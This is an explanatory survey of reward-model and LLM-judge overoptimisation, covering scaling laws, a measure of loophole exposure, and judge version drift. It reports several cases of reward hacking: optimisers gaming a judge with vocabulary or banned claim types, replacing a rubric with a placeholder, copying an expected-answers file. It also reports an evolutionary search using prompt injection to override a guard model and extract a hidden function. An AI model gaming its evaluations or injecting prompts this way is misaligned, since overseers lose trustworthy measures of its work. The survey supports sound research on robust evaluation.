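*Overoptimisation* means continuing to optimise a proxy score after the designer's objective stops improving or starts to fall. The best-known measurements of it date from 2022 and concern chatbots, which developers often train with a reward model. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer.

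Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human ratings to trace the whole curve would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores were not used in the optimisation.

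The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, a chatbot writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far each method had moved from the original chatbot. To calculate it, divide each answer's probability under the optimised system by its probability under the original, take the logarithm, and average over the optimised system's answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

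Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The coefficient *a* describes the early gains and *b* the damage that builds up later, and each method has its own values. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, best-of-*n* would peak at about 1,400 answers with a gain of 1.25. Generating 60,000 answers would take over 40 times as much work and reduce the gain to 1.16, while the proxy score kept rising.

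Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Since the normal model can't produce a fall in gold score, the researchers attribute most of the fall to extremal effects. Their formula suggests that retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimisation would reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional loss.

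Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-*n* before reaching its peak, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues did not test evolutionary search, which resembles reinforcement learning in that each step starts from the result of the previous one.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), they trained models to summarise text directly from preference data. When they allowed large changes from the original model, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. But GPT-4 judged the summaries, so the decline was measured by another language model, whose judgments may differ from people's.

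### How much optimisation the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller.

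One argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and sets two limits on the gain. First, a system that stays within a KL divergence of *K* can't concentrate on the best answers enough to gain more than √(2*K*) standard deviations. Second, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data doesn't distinguish the rest from average answers. The best of 2*M* normal draws is at most about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the mean, so no method of learning from the comparisons can gain more than that.

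Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log *M*, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the divergence and 1.4 times the gain. In best-of-*n*, divergence grows only with log *n*, so the number of answers worth generating can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

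They tested the predicted gain with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the square root of log *M* when the labels were noisy. The advantage of the square root over plain log *M* was clearer for the larger proxies. The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. The theory predicts a ceiling that levels off, and does not itself explain why true quality falls after the peak.

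The result is relevant to Google Cloud's suggestion of fitting a scoring formula to an expert's choices between pairs of programs. An engineer with a few hundred choices could justify a modest search, but would need many times more data to support a slightly better result. The rule's constants would differ, since a formula with a handful of features needs far less data than a reward model. A judge that works from a prompt alone has no *M* to put into the rule, because nobody has trained it on comparisons of the engineer's programs. With such a judge, the engineer could find where true quality peaks only by measuring it as the search runs.

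## How searches exploit a judge's errors

A judge's error can mislead a search only if the search produces a candidate that triggers the error and the resulting score helps that candidate survive. If the engineer's judge greatly overrates routines with rhyming comments but the editing model never writes in rhyme, the error does no harm. A half-point bonus for comments that contain the word "simple" could do far more damage, because the editing model probably writes such comments often.

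### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into one number, which they call *exposure*:

exposure = candidates per step × share of candidates with the pattern × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate here is the share of bad candidates with a given pattern that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of these candidates that the judge is expected to accept at each step.

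Lyu and colleagues tested the idea in reinforcement learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered mathematics problems, a judge compared each answer with the correct one, and training made the accepted answers more likely. The exploits were 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept as correct. In one run, the model produced 256 answers per step. One pattern made up 2.13% of them and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure, the expected number of accepted answers per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but it made up only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4, and training exploited the first pattern instead.

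The untrained model wrote only 19 content-free answers in 174,760 attempts, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that included them. They varied how common each pattern was so that its frequency didn't depend on how often the judge accepted it. They ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, three of them without the added patterns. An exact checker, which did not influence training, recorded when the judge accepted wrong answers.

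Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five runs, it was neither. Lyu and colleagues also trained six models on just two patterns each, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other had either a higher frequency or a higher false-positive rate. All six models first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

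A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether training would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on an equal mix of correct and wrong answers, and training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The older model it was fine-tuned from was right 93.3% of the time, and training exploited it in one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted two of the content-free patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the older model. Newer judges can have the same problem. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted one content-free answer on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each one on at most 1.5%.

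Exposure describes the model before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, training moved to a different one, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of content-free answers on both kinds of problem, so they were no easier to fool on the hard ones.

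The difference probably comes from how the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. The model answers each problem eight times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation to get a weight, which sets how strongly training reinforces that answer. If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of those gets 0.54. An undeserved pass on a hard problem is often the only pass in its group, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that it carried about 2.6 times as much weight as one on an easy problem. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which may account for part of the gap.

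The experiment used one small model, known exploits and patterns that the researchers had planted. It is good evidence that frequency and false-positive rate matter jointly, but it can't show how often exploitation would occur if no patterns had been planted.

### From changing weights to fixed ones

In evolutionary search, the editing model's weights stay fixed. A pattern spreads because candidates that contain it become parents, and their code appears in later prompts. How often the model produces the pattern therefore depends on which candidates the search has already selected.

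Rare patterns are probably more dangerous in evolutionary search than in reinforcement learning. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, a pattern received between 234 and 804 undeserved passes before exploitation took hold. An evolutionary search may need only one, because an edit usually keeps most of the parent's code, so the children inherit the pattern. Suppose the editing model adds a flattering comment to one routine in a thousand, and the judge overrates 30% of those routines by enough to make them parents. A search of 10,000 candidates would produce three such parents on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. At the same rates, exposure in the reinforcement-learning experiment would have been less than 0.1 per step, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold in the main runs.

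Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, provide some evidence of how much a new program's score depends on the prompt. They recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks and picked out 36 moments when a run found a new best program. For each one, they gave a language model the prompt that had produced the program ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. Part of that surely reflects what the parent program had already scored, since its code is in the prompt.

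They also found that about 30% of the lines added during a run were identical to lines that the same line of descent had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. These searches used computed scores, so the result is not direct evidence about judges. But if flattering comments recur in the same way, a search that deletes one may soon add it back.

GRPO's formula has no counterpart in evolutionary selection, but gaming may still make up a larger share of accepted edits when the problem is harder. If one edit in a hundred is a real improvement that the judge rewards, and another one in a hundred gets a better grade through the judge's errors, half of the accepted edits are gaming. If a harder problem reduces real improvements to one edit in a thousand and the rate of gaming edits stays the same, that share rises to ten in eleven. Nobody appears to have tested this in an evolutionary search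 with a judge.

### A search for novel hypotheses

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, studied a judge-guided search that did not change any weights. They used scientific claims that a computer could check exactly, so they could compare what the judge rewarded with what was true.

The claims concern two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of every neural network in a small family, and HPOBench lists the accuracy of a simple network under 30,000 combinations of settings. Each claim is that a particular change helps more, or less, when another part of the design has a particular value. On NAS-Bench-201, a claim counts as true if the two effects differ in the stated direction by at least 2 percentage points on all three image collections. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims on NAS-Bench-201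 are true, as are 41 of the 296 on HPOBench.

A language model proposed ten claims per run, either from a plain request (*direct generation*) or within a *harness*, the set of instructions and steps around the model. A harness can assign the model roles, make it draft extra claims and discard some, and include up to 150 words of strategy. An optimiser based on Claude Opus 5.5 read the results of earlier runs and proposed changes to the harness, in three rounds of three candidates. The judge, also Claude Opus 5.5, rated each run's claims from 1 to 10 for novelty and for quality, and the optimiser aimed to raise the total.

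Yang and Shi evolved this harness with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, then applied it unchanged to the other models and to HPOBench. The table compares 24 runs of direct generation with 24 runs of the harness. Precision is the share of distinct claims that were true. A surprising truth is a true claim that a panel of other language models rated less than 50% likely.

| Table and model | Precision | Judge's total, 2 to 20 | Surprising truths per run |
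|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 0.79 → 0.43 | not judged in this test | 3.54 → 4.25 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 0.87 → 0.28 | 8.25 → 8.88 | 6.96 → 2.75 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 0.69 → 0.26 | 8.04 → 8.63 | 4.08 → 2.58 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 0.82 → 0.43 | 8.12 → 9.17 | 5.33 → 4.33 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 0.90 → 0.42 | 8.17 → 9.96 | 5.38 → 4.25 |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 → 0.35 | 8.33 → 8.63 | 3.33 → 3.50 |

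The judge's ratings rose in every case where the team collected them, while precision fell by 46% to 68%. The optimiser had tried only nine harnesses, so very little selection was enough to make the ratings and precision diverge.

The cause is visible in the strategy text, which banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious": claims about a change whose effect depends on the current value of the part being changed, and claims about conditions that leave that part unused. On NAS-Bench-201, claims of the first type are true 27.5% of the time. Claims about removing a connection from the network, a broader group that includes the second type, are true 17.3% of the time, and all other claims are true 6.7% of the time. This last group made up 3% of Opus's claims under direct generation and 82% under the harness.

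The ban doesn't explain everything, because on HPOBench the harness also led to worse claims of the same type. All of its claims there belonged to the remaining group, and 35% to 43% of them were true. When the same models proposed claims in that group by direct generation, 80% to 96% were true. On NAS-Bench-201, direct generation produced too few such claims for a comparison.

Only part of this is gaming. The panel had found the harness's claims less likely, so the judge may have been right to rate them as more novel. The judge's quality rating should have fallen enough to offset the false claims, but it did not. Before any optimisation, that rating had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of true claims across 72 runs. An engineer who checked the judge then would have correctly concluded that its ratings contained information about truth, but the optimiser raised the total through novelty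 instead.

Yang and Shi then tested whether the judge's preference came from the harness's style. They removed the one-sentence explanation attached to each claim, and the judge still preferred the harness's claims in four of the six comparisons. They also had a second judge, GPT-6 Astra, score all the runs. In every comparison it rated the harness's claims higher for novelty, by 0.83 to 1.08 points, and lower for quality, by 0.54 to 1.00 points. Its total score therefore rose by no more than 0.33 points. Its quality scores revealed the problem, but a designer who looked only at the total would have missed it.

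These six comparisons all test one harness from one run of the optimiser, so they show that optimising for a judge can destroy precision, but not how often it does. Opus was also both the judge and the source of the proposals, which may have made it easier for the optimiser to suit the judge's preferences.

### A selection step that did raise verified results

The same study produced a more successful harness with an optimiser that tried to maximise the number of true claims that other models doubted, with truth read from the table. In this harness, the model drafts 30 claims. In a separate call, it is told to keep ten that it considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to put below 50%.

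Yang and Shi tested it with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201. Precision rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and surprising truths rose from 3.54 to 5.17 per run. They also calculated *excess truth*, the number of true claims minus the number expected from the panel's probabilities. A claim to which the panel gave a 30% probability adds 0.7 if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false. Excess truth rose by 1.77 per run.

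The second call seems to be responsible. Choosing ten claims at random from the same drafts gave an excess truth of 1.32, close to the 1.10 for direct generation, while the harness's choices gave 2.87. Drafting 30 claims and keeping those most likely to be true was no better than direct generation on this measure, though that comparison favours the harness because claims everyone expects add little to excess truth.

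Yang and Shi first noticed this harness because it did best on excess truth in a review of 19 evaluations. Selecting the best result in this way can inflate it through the optimiser's curse, but the gain shrank only from 1.98 to 1.77 in fresh runs. The gain is less certain to extend to other claims, because about ten claims that recur across runs account for most of it. Without them, the advantage over direct generation nearly disappears in the original comparison. The 90% interval for the gain, including uncertainty about which claims recur, is 0.38 to 3.30.

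It is also unclear whether the instructions work as written. When the team separately asked Sonnet for probabilities, it rated only 27% of the kept claims at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of the discarded ones. Sonnet may have followed some other rule that happened to select better claims. The exact check could show that the kept claims were true more often, but not why.

### Better scores through vocabulary alone

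Wahi reports that an optimiser raised a judge's score without changing the quality of the work. The system being optimised reviewed contract clauses for compliance problems and gave a decision and a reason for each clause. A judge checked whether the reason matched one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser, a second language model, repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions and kept changes that raised the pass rate.

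The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser's new instructions made the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

Nothing in the record of earlier changes had shown that the judge preferred these words. According to Wahi, copying the vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than reviewing contracts better. In terms of exposure, the editing model could easily produce the pattern because professional boilerplate is normal to write, and the judge often accepted it.

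Wahi gives no example of the passage and reports only one such run. The two percentages also can't both be shares of the same full set of cases in any test suite described, so the set of explanations being scored probably changed. The direction of the result is still informative because the company measured defect-finding separately. The judge's pass rate alone would have made the rewrite look like a large improvement in reasoning.

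An engineer's simplicity judge has the same weakness if it rewards reassuring comments and names. A language model can easily add these, and they can't break the program, so tests of correctness and speed wouldn't catch them.

### Prompts that describe the exploit

One advantage of optimising text rather than weights is that people can read the result. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested how much this helps in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They used the prompt optimiser GEPA to improve the instructions for a fixed model, Qwen3-30B, and compared this with training copies of the model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Each task had a scoring flaw that the researchers knew about.

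In one task scored by a language-model grader, a model had to connect two words through a chain in which neighbouring words appear in the same common phrase, as "step" and "game" do in "step up your game". It also had to list every reason why each link might be invalid. The grader read this list along with the chain, so an honest list made the grader more likely to reject a link. The model could score better by writing that all its links were fine.

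In the other two tasks, the scoring rule itself rewarded bad behaviour in half the cases. One task rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers, and the other rewarded it for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

When an evolved prompt often led the model to exploit a flaw, the prompt usually described the exploit in plain language. A language-model monitor found these descriptions more reliably than signs of exploitation in the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete those instructions from the prompts. The proxy score fell, but the true score rose and exploitation became less common. The judges used for these measurements agreed with human annotators on 88% of the labels checked.

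Most of the runs explicitly told the optimiser to look for exploits, because the models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest them. This request probably made the descriptions clearer, although prompts were still easier to monitor in runs without it. The reluctance also means that exposure may depend on the instructions. An editing model told to raise the judge's score by any means could produce exploits that it would rarely write when asked for a simpler program.

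Exploitation may be unusually easy to spot in prompts, because they tell another model what to do and so normally have to put the strategy into words. A program that benefits from flattering names and comments doesn't state that they are there to impress the judge. But exploitation can be hard to see even in a prompt if the model already behaves in the way the judge rewards. In an earlier version of the word task, the model hardly ever criticised itself whatever the prompt said, so the evolved prompts didn't have to mention self-criticism. Similarly, if an editing model's usual style already appeals to the judge, there may be no suspicious change to find. In rare cases, Biddulph and Carroll also saw prompts that led to exploitation indirectly.

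### Coded evaluators are gamed too

Searches also exploit ordinary code. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit approximate checks, and Wahi describes two loopholes in the code around a judge. In one, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any scores, and the evaluation code silently filled in a 3 for every quality. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt. In the other, systems under test found a file of expected answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the file, the score was 68.1%.

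A coded score can also reward programs that happen to suit the particular test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that four frameworks had evolved for programming contests and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, a program from ShinkaEvolve had improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones.

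The AlphaEvolve mathematics study also includes a case where code computed the score correctly but a language model inside the evaluation was the weak point. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to write programs that solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings.

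Within minutes, the search found questions that should have won $110 every time. But the programs earned only $83 on average, because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The editing model's suggestions then began to include prompt injection, which means writing input that overrides a model's instructions. The last program told the guard that its role was suspended and that it must tell the truth, and it won $110 every time.

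In a second game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking a language model questions about it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but the best programs found wordings that made it do so. Restricting its replies to "yes" and "no" stopped the leak, though the model still gave many wrong answers. These games are artificial, and the models answered questions rather than grading candidates. The results are still direct evidence that evolutionary program search can find and exploit a language model's weaknesses without changes to the editing model's weights.

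A loophole in code is usually easier to close, and the designer can then run the old winners through the repaired evaluator to see which ones fail. Yang and Shi did something similar after an audit found a mistake in their formula for surprise. The formula counted all probability not assigned to one direction as belief in the opposite direction, even when the panel expected no effect. They asked the panel for separate probabilities for each direction and for no effect, rescored the old runs, and found that an apparent gain for Claude models had disappeared.

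A judge is harder to repair than a coded test. Wahi found this when rewriting the code-quality rubric, and when Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, training produced another. A judge's grade can also depend on parts of a candidate that a coded test ignores. For example, comments and variable names don't affect a sorting routine's measured speed, so the editing model can't use them to raise a speed score, but their wording can affect a simplicity grade.

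Until it is fixed, a loophole in a coded test can do more damage than a judge's error. If a program can make the timer record zero seconds, its speed score may have no upper limit, whereas a judge can't award more than 10. A judge may also recognise cheating that a numerical test accepts, and the search for bijections used one partly for this purpose.

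## How the score and the objective drift apart during a run

An engineer who tests a judge before a search learns how accurate it is for the current programs, prompt and model version. The score begins to drift from the objective when any of these changes, or when the engineer's criteria change. An unnoticed fault in the evaluation code or labels can have the same effect. In each case, the score can keep rising while the programs get no better.

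### Candidates outside the evaluator's range

The effect of extremal Goodhart's law can get worse with each generation of an evolutionary search. The search builds on the unusual candidates that the evaluator overrates, so the next generation is more unusual and the evaluator's errors are probably larger.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, demonstrate this drift with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They trained a surrogate, a model that predicts an evaluation's result using fewer resources than the evaluation itself, on variants close to the natural protein. They then used it to guide a search through more distant variants. As the selected proteins moved away from the training examples, the surrogate's score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The paper doesn't report the type of surrogate or the number of search rounds,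 so it doesn't show how quickly the gap develops.

Errors can also grow suddenly, because the property may follow different rules in a new region. A computer network, for example, loses almost no data until traffic exceeds its capacity, and then losses jump. *Janus* tests how well several standard prediction models, all fitted to the same 12 simulations, locate this jump in eight new network settings. The best model missed by 2.1 steps on average, where a step is the gap between one tested number of senders and the next. A formula written by a language model and fitted to the same simulations missed by 0.5 steps, probably because it already included a capacity limit.

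Letting the search change more of a system can also take it outside the range where the score tracks the objective. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evolved parts of a search engine in which a language model answers a query by generating the identifiers of relevant documents. A full test required training a billion-parameter model for five hours, so during the search they trained a tiny model for 20 minutes on each candidate's design. The score was the tiny model's recall, the share of all relevant documents that appeared in its first 100 results.

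| What the search could change | Recall, tiny model | Recall, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting system) | 52.3% | 85.8% |
| How documents get their identifiers | 61.5% | 87.4% |
| The same, plus how to separate documents with matching identifiers | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| The training objective | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| The whole system, including the training objective | 62.9% | 76.1% |

The searches that could change the training objective started from a proxy recall of 52.1%. When the search could change the whole system, proxy recall rose by almost 11 points to 62.9%, but the full model's recall fell by almost 10. The proxy score alone didn't show this decline, since it was slightly higher than the 61.5% reached by changing only the identifiers, which had improved the full model.

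Nian and colleagues suggest that better identifiers help a model of any size, but a training objective that suits a tiny model may not suit one a thousand times larger. Across 21 programs that changed only the identifiers, the tiny and full models' results had a rank correlation of 0.90. Across five programs from searches that could change the training objective, the correlation was −0.80. Five programs are too few to estimate a correlation, but all five raised the proxy score while lowering the full model's recall. An engineer who validates a judge on edits to a single function therefore shouldn't assume it will work when the search can rewrite the whole file.

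Both evaluators were learned models, not prompted judges. The protein surrogate had a known set of training examples, so the researchers could measure how far the search had moved from them. The retrieval team trained a new tiny model for every candidate, so its errors came from the difference in size rather than from old training data. A prompted judge's training data includes far more varied code than either model's did, and like the formula for network losses, the judge may capture general rules that still apply in new regions. An engineer therefore can't use these two studies to predict how far a search can go before a simplicity judge fails, or how much true simplicity would fall.

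*PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between an unchanged prompted judge and the intended human standard when the cases change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which had language models score student essays, provides some evidence that a judge's errors depend on what it is grading. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and measured the judges' errors against a second person's, so that chance errors in the sorting would not create a false pattern. In two of the four sets of essays, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays, relative to the human scores. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth.

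If a simplicity judge scored simpler programs more harshly, its scores would understate progress late in a run, when most programs are simple, and if it scored them more generously, its scores would exaggerate progress. The candidates might stay in the same order either way, so the search could be unaffected while the engineer misjudged how much it had achieved.

### When the judge changes

Providers update and retire models. Sunkavalli notes that several model names are aliases that can later refer to a different model. One of the 12 judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study when its provider classed it as a legacy model.

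The other effect was on the scores themselves. On 977 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, all five of the version changes that Sunkavalli tested moved the average score by more than chance could explain. The changes were:

- Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5: up 45 points
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6: down 133 points
- Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6: down 19 points
- Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite: up 125 points
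- Llama 3.3 to Llama 4: down 71 points

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well in both years. Comparing the judges' correlations with human scores would hardly reveal such shifts, since all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

A shift in the average is also the easiest change to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate it from two more serious ones by writing a judge's score for a candidate *x* as

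*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of each criterion, *w* is the weight of each, *b* is an offset, and *g* turns the total into a score. Changing *b* makes the judge stricter or more lenient without reordering the candidates, but changing *w* can reorder them. For example, if a new simplicity judge gives less weight to names and more to nesting, a well-named but deeply nested routine will fall behind a poorly named one with little nesting. If *g* becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost every candidate the same score.

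Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals and checked what would happen to a pipeline that kept the top 30%.

| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
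| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of this turnover is noise, since the same version also changes its selection when it scores the proposals twice. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover beyond that noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma had the largest increase even though its average score barely moved, and that small shift could be chance. The new Gemma scored weak proposals much lower than the old one did and strong proposals higher, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the average.

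The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each, and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so it had failed only at turning its assessment into a score. On a separate set of code reviews, the same version became more lenient but could still tell good from bad, so losing that ability on one kind of material doesn't imply losing it on another.

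A newer judge isn't reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of judgments. Only the step from the 1.7-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a robust gain in accuracy.

### Prompts and examples

A revised prompt can change a judge as much as a new model can. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change in scoring policy by keeping the same model but telling it to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure between two. Someone who saw only the falling scores could not tell whether the candidates had become worse or the judge had become stricter.

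Rewording a prompt can change a judge's scores even when the meaning stays the same. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt, the collapsed Mistral judge recovered part of its spread of scores, while its predecessor's scores were unaffected. Sunkavalli reworded the essay rubrics and checked whether the judges stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient. They mostly did in Portuguese, where the Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between two rankings) was 0.89, but in English the correlation was only 0.56.

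The judge's context can change during a run even when nobody edits the prompt. Suppose the engineer's judge is given the three best routines so far as examples of simple code. Whenever a new routine enters the top three, the standard changes for every later candidate. If one of the three is overrated, it may also lead the judge to overrate similar programs.

Evidence on this last possibility is thin, but Zhang and Yang found that irrelevant context can have a sizeable effect. When they gave judges a list of defects from a different proposal, the old Qwen's scores for sound proposals fell by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by 0.30. The two versions therefore differed in how much unrelated criticism changed their scores, as well as in how strict they were.

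### Old and new scores in one database

After the judge changes, the database contains grades from both versions. In the earlier lucky-score example, where grades run from 0 to 1 with a random error of 0.1, a child that is truly better than its parent by 0.05 gets the higher grade about 64% of the time if the same judge grades both.

If the old judge graded the parent and the new judge is stricter by 0.133, the largest fall in Sunkavalli's study converted to this scale, the better child wins only 28% of the time. The search appears to have stalled, and old programs remain parents because the new judge grades new programs more strictly.

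A more lenient judge causes the opposite problem. If its scores are higher by 0.125, the size of the shift between the two Nova models, a child that is truly worse by 0.05 beats its parent 70% of the time. Scores climb, and the engineer may mistake this for a breakthrough. A fixed gate, such as a threshold of 0.6, also suddenly becomes harder or easier to pass when the judge changes.

If only the offset has changed, the engineer can estimate it and adjust the stored scores. No formula applied to the old scores can correct a change in ranking, because two programs with the same old score may deserve different new ones. For Qwen and Gemma, Zhang and Yang found that even a linear conversion fitted to all the proposals in their larger set explained less than 8% of the variation in individual score changes. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, its scores contain too little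 information for a conversion.

Regrading the whole database with the new judge puts the surviving programs on one scale, but it can't restore the lineages that died out under the old judge's scores. A search that compares each child directly with its parent avoids mixing the two scales in that comparison, though the parents still reflect selection under the old judge.

### Failures that still produce a number

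A broken evaluator is more dangerous when it keeps returning plausible scores than when it crashes, because a crash is easy to notice. In Wahi's case of the deleted rubric, the default score of 3 lowered the measured error from 0.96 to 0.92.

For example, suppose experts rate five programs 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that ranks them perfectly but scores each one point too high has an average error of 1. A judge that always gives 3 has an average error of only 0.4, although it can't tell any program from another. Wahi's system promoted a broken prompt, and people found this only through an audit. The default value had unintentionally become part of the objective.

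The same kind of code can also reject good work. In another case, a new prompt made the system return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring script expected a different format and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, either the run stopped, or the pass rate dropped to zero and the system discarded the prompt.

Wrong labels do damage more gradually. Wahi's contract reviewers had marked which clauses broke the rules, and a program converted their feedback into reference labels. The program labelled a clause acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer had written that the clause was unacceptable. It therefore labelled as compliant one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses.

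The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed an incorrect label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then tried to fix this correct behaviour by removing the tax rules from the system's instructions. The system's measured score improved, but it could no longer do part of its job. Wahi doesn't report how much the change reduced accuracy on other agreements, and warns against inferring from these cases how common such failures are.

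The same problem could arise in evolutionary program search if a test is wrong. If the engineer's expected output for lists with repeated numbers leaves out the repeats, a correct sorting routine will fail that test. The search will favour routines that drop the repeats, and later generations will inherit the fault. The error in the test stays the same throughout the run, but the programs fit it more closely over time.

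Careful study design may not catch such an error, as Yang and Shi's faulty measure of surprise shows. Each claim they tested said that a change to a network helps more or less under some condition. At first, they asked the panel only how likely "more" was and subtracted the answer from 100 to get the likelihood of "less".

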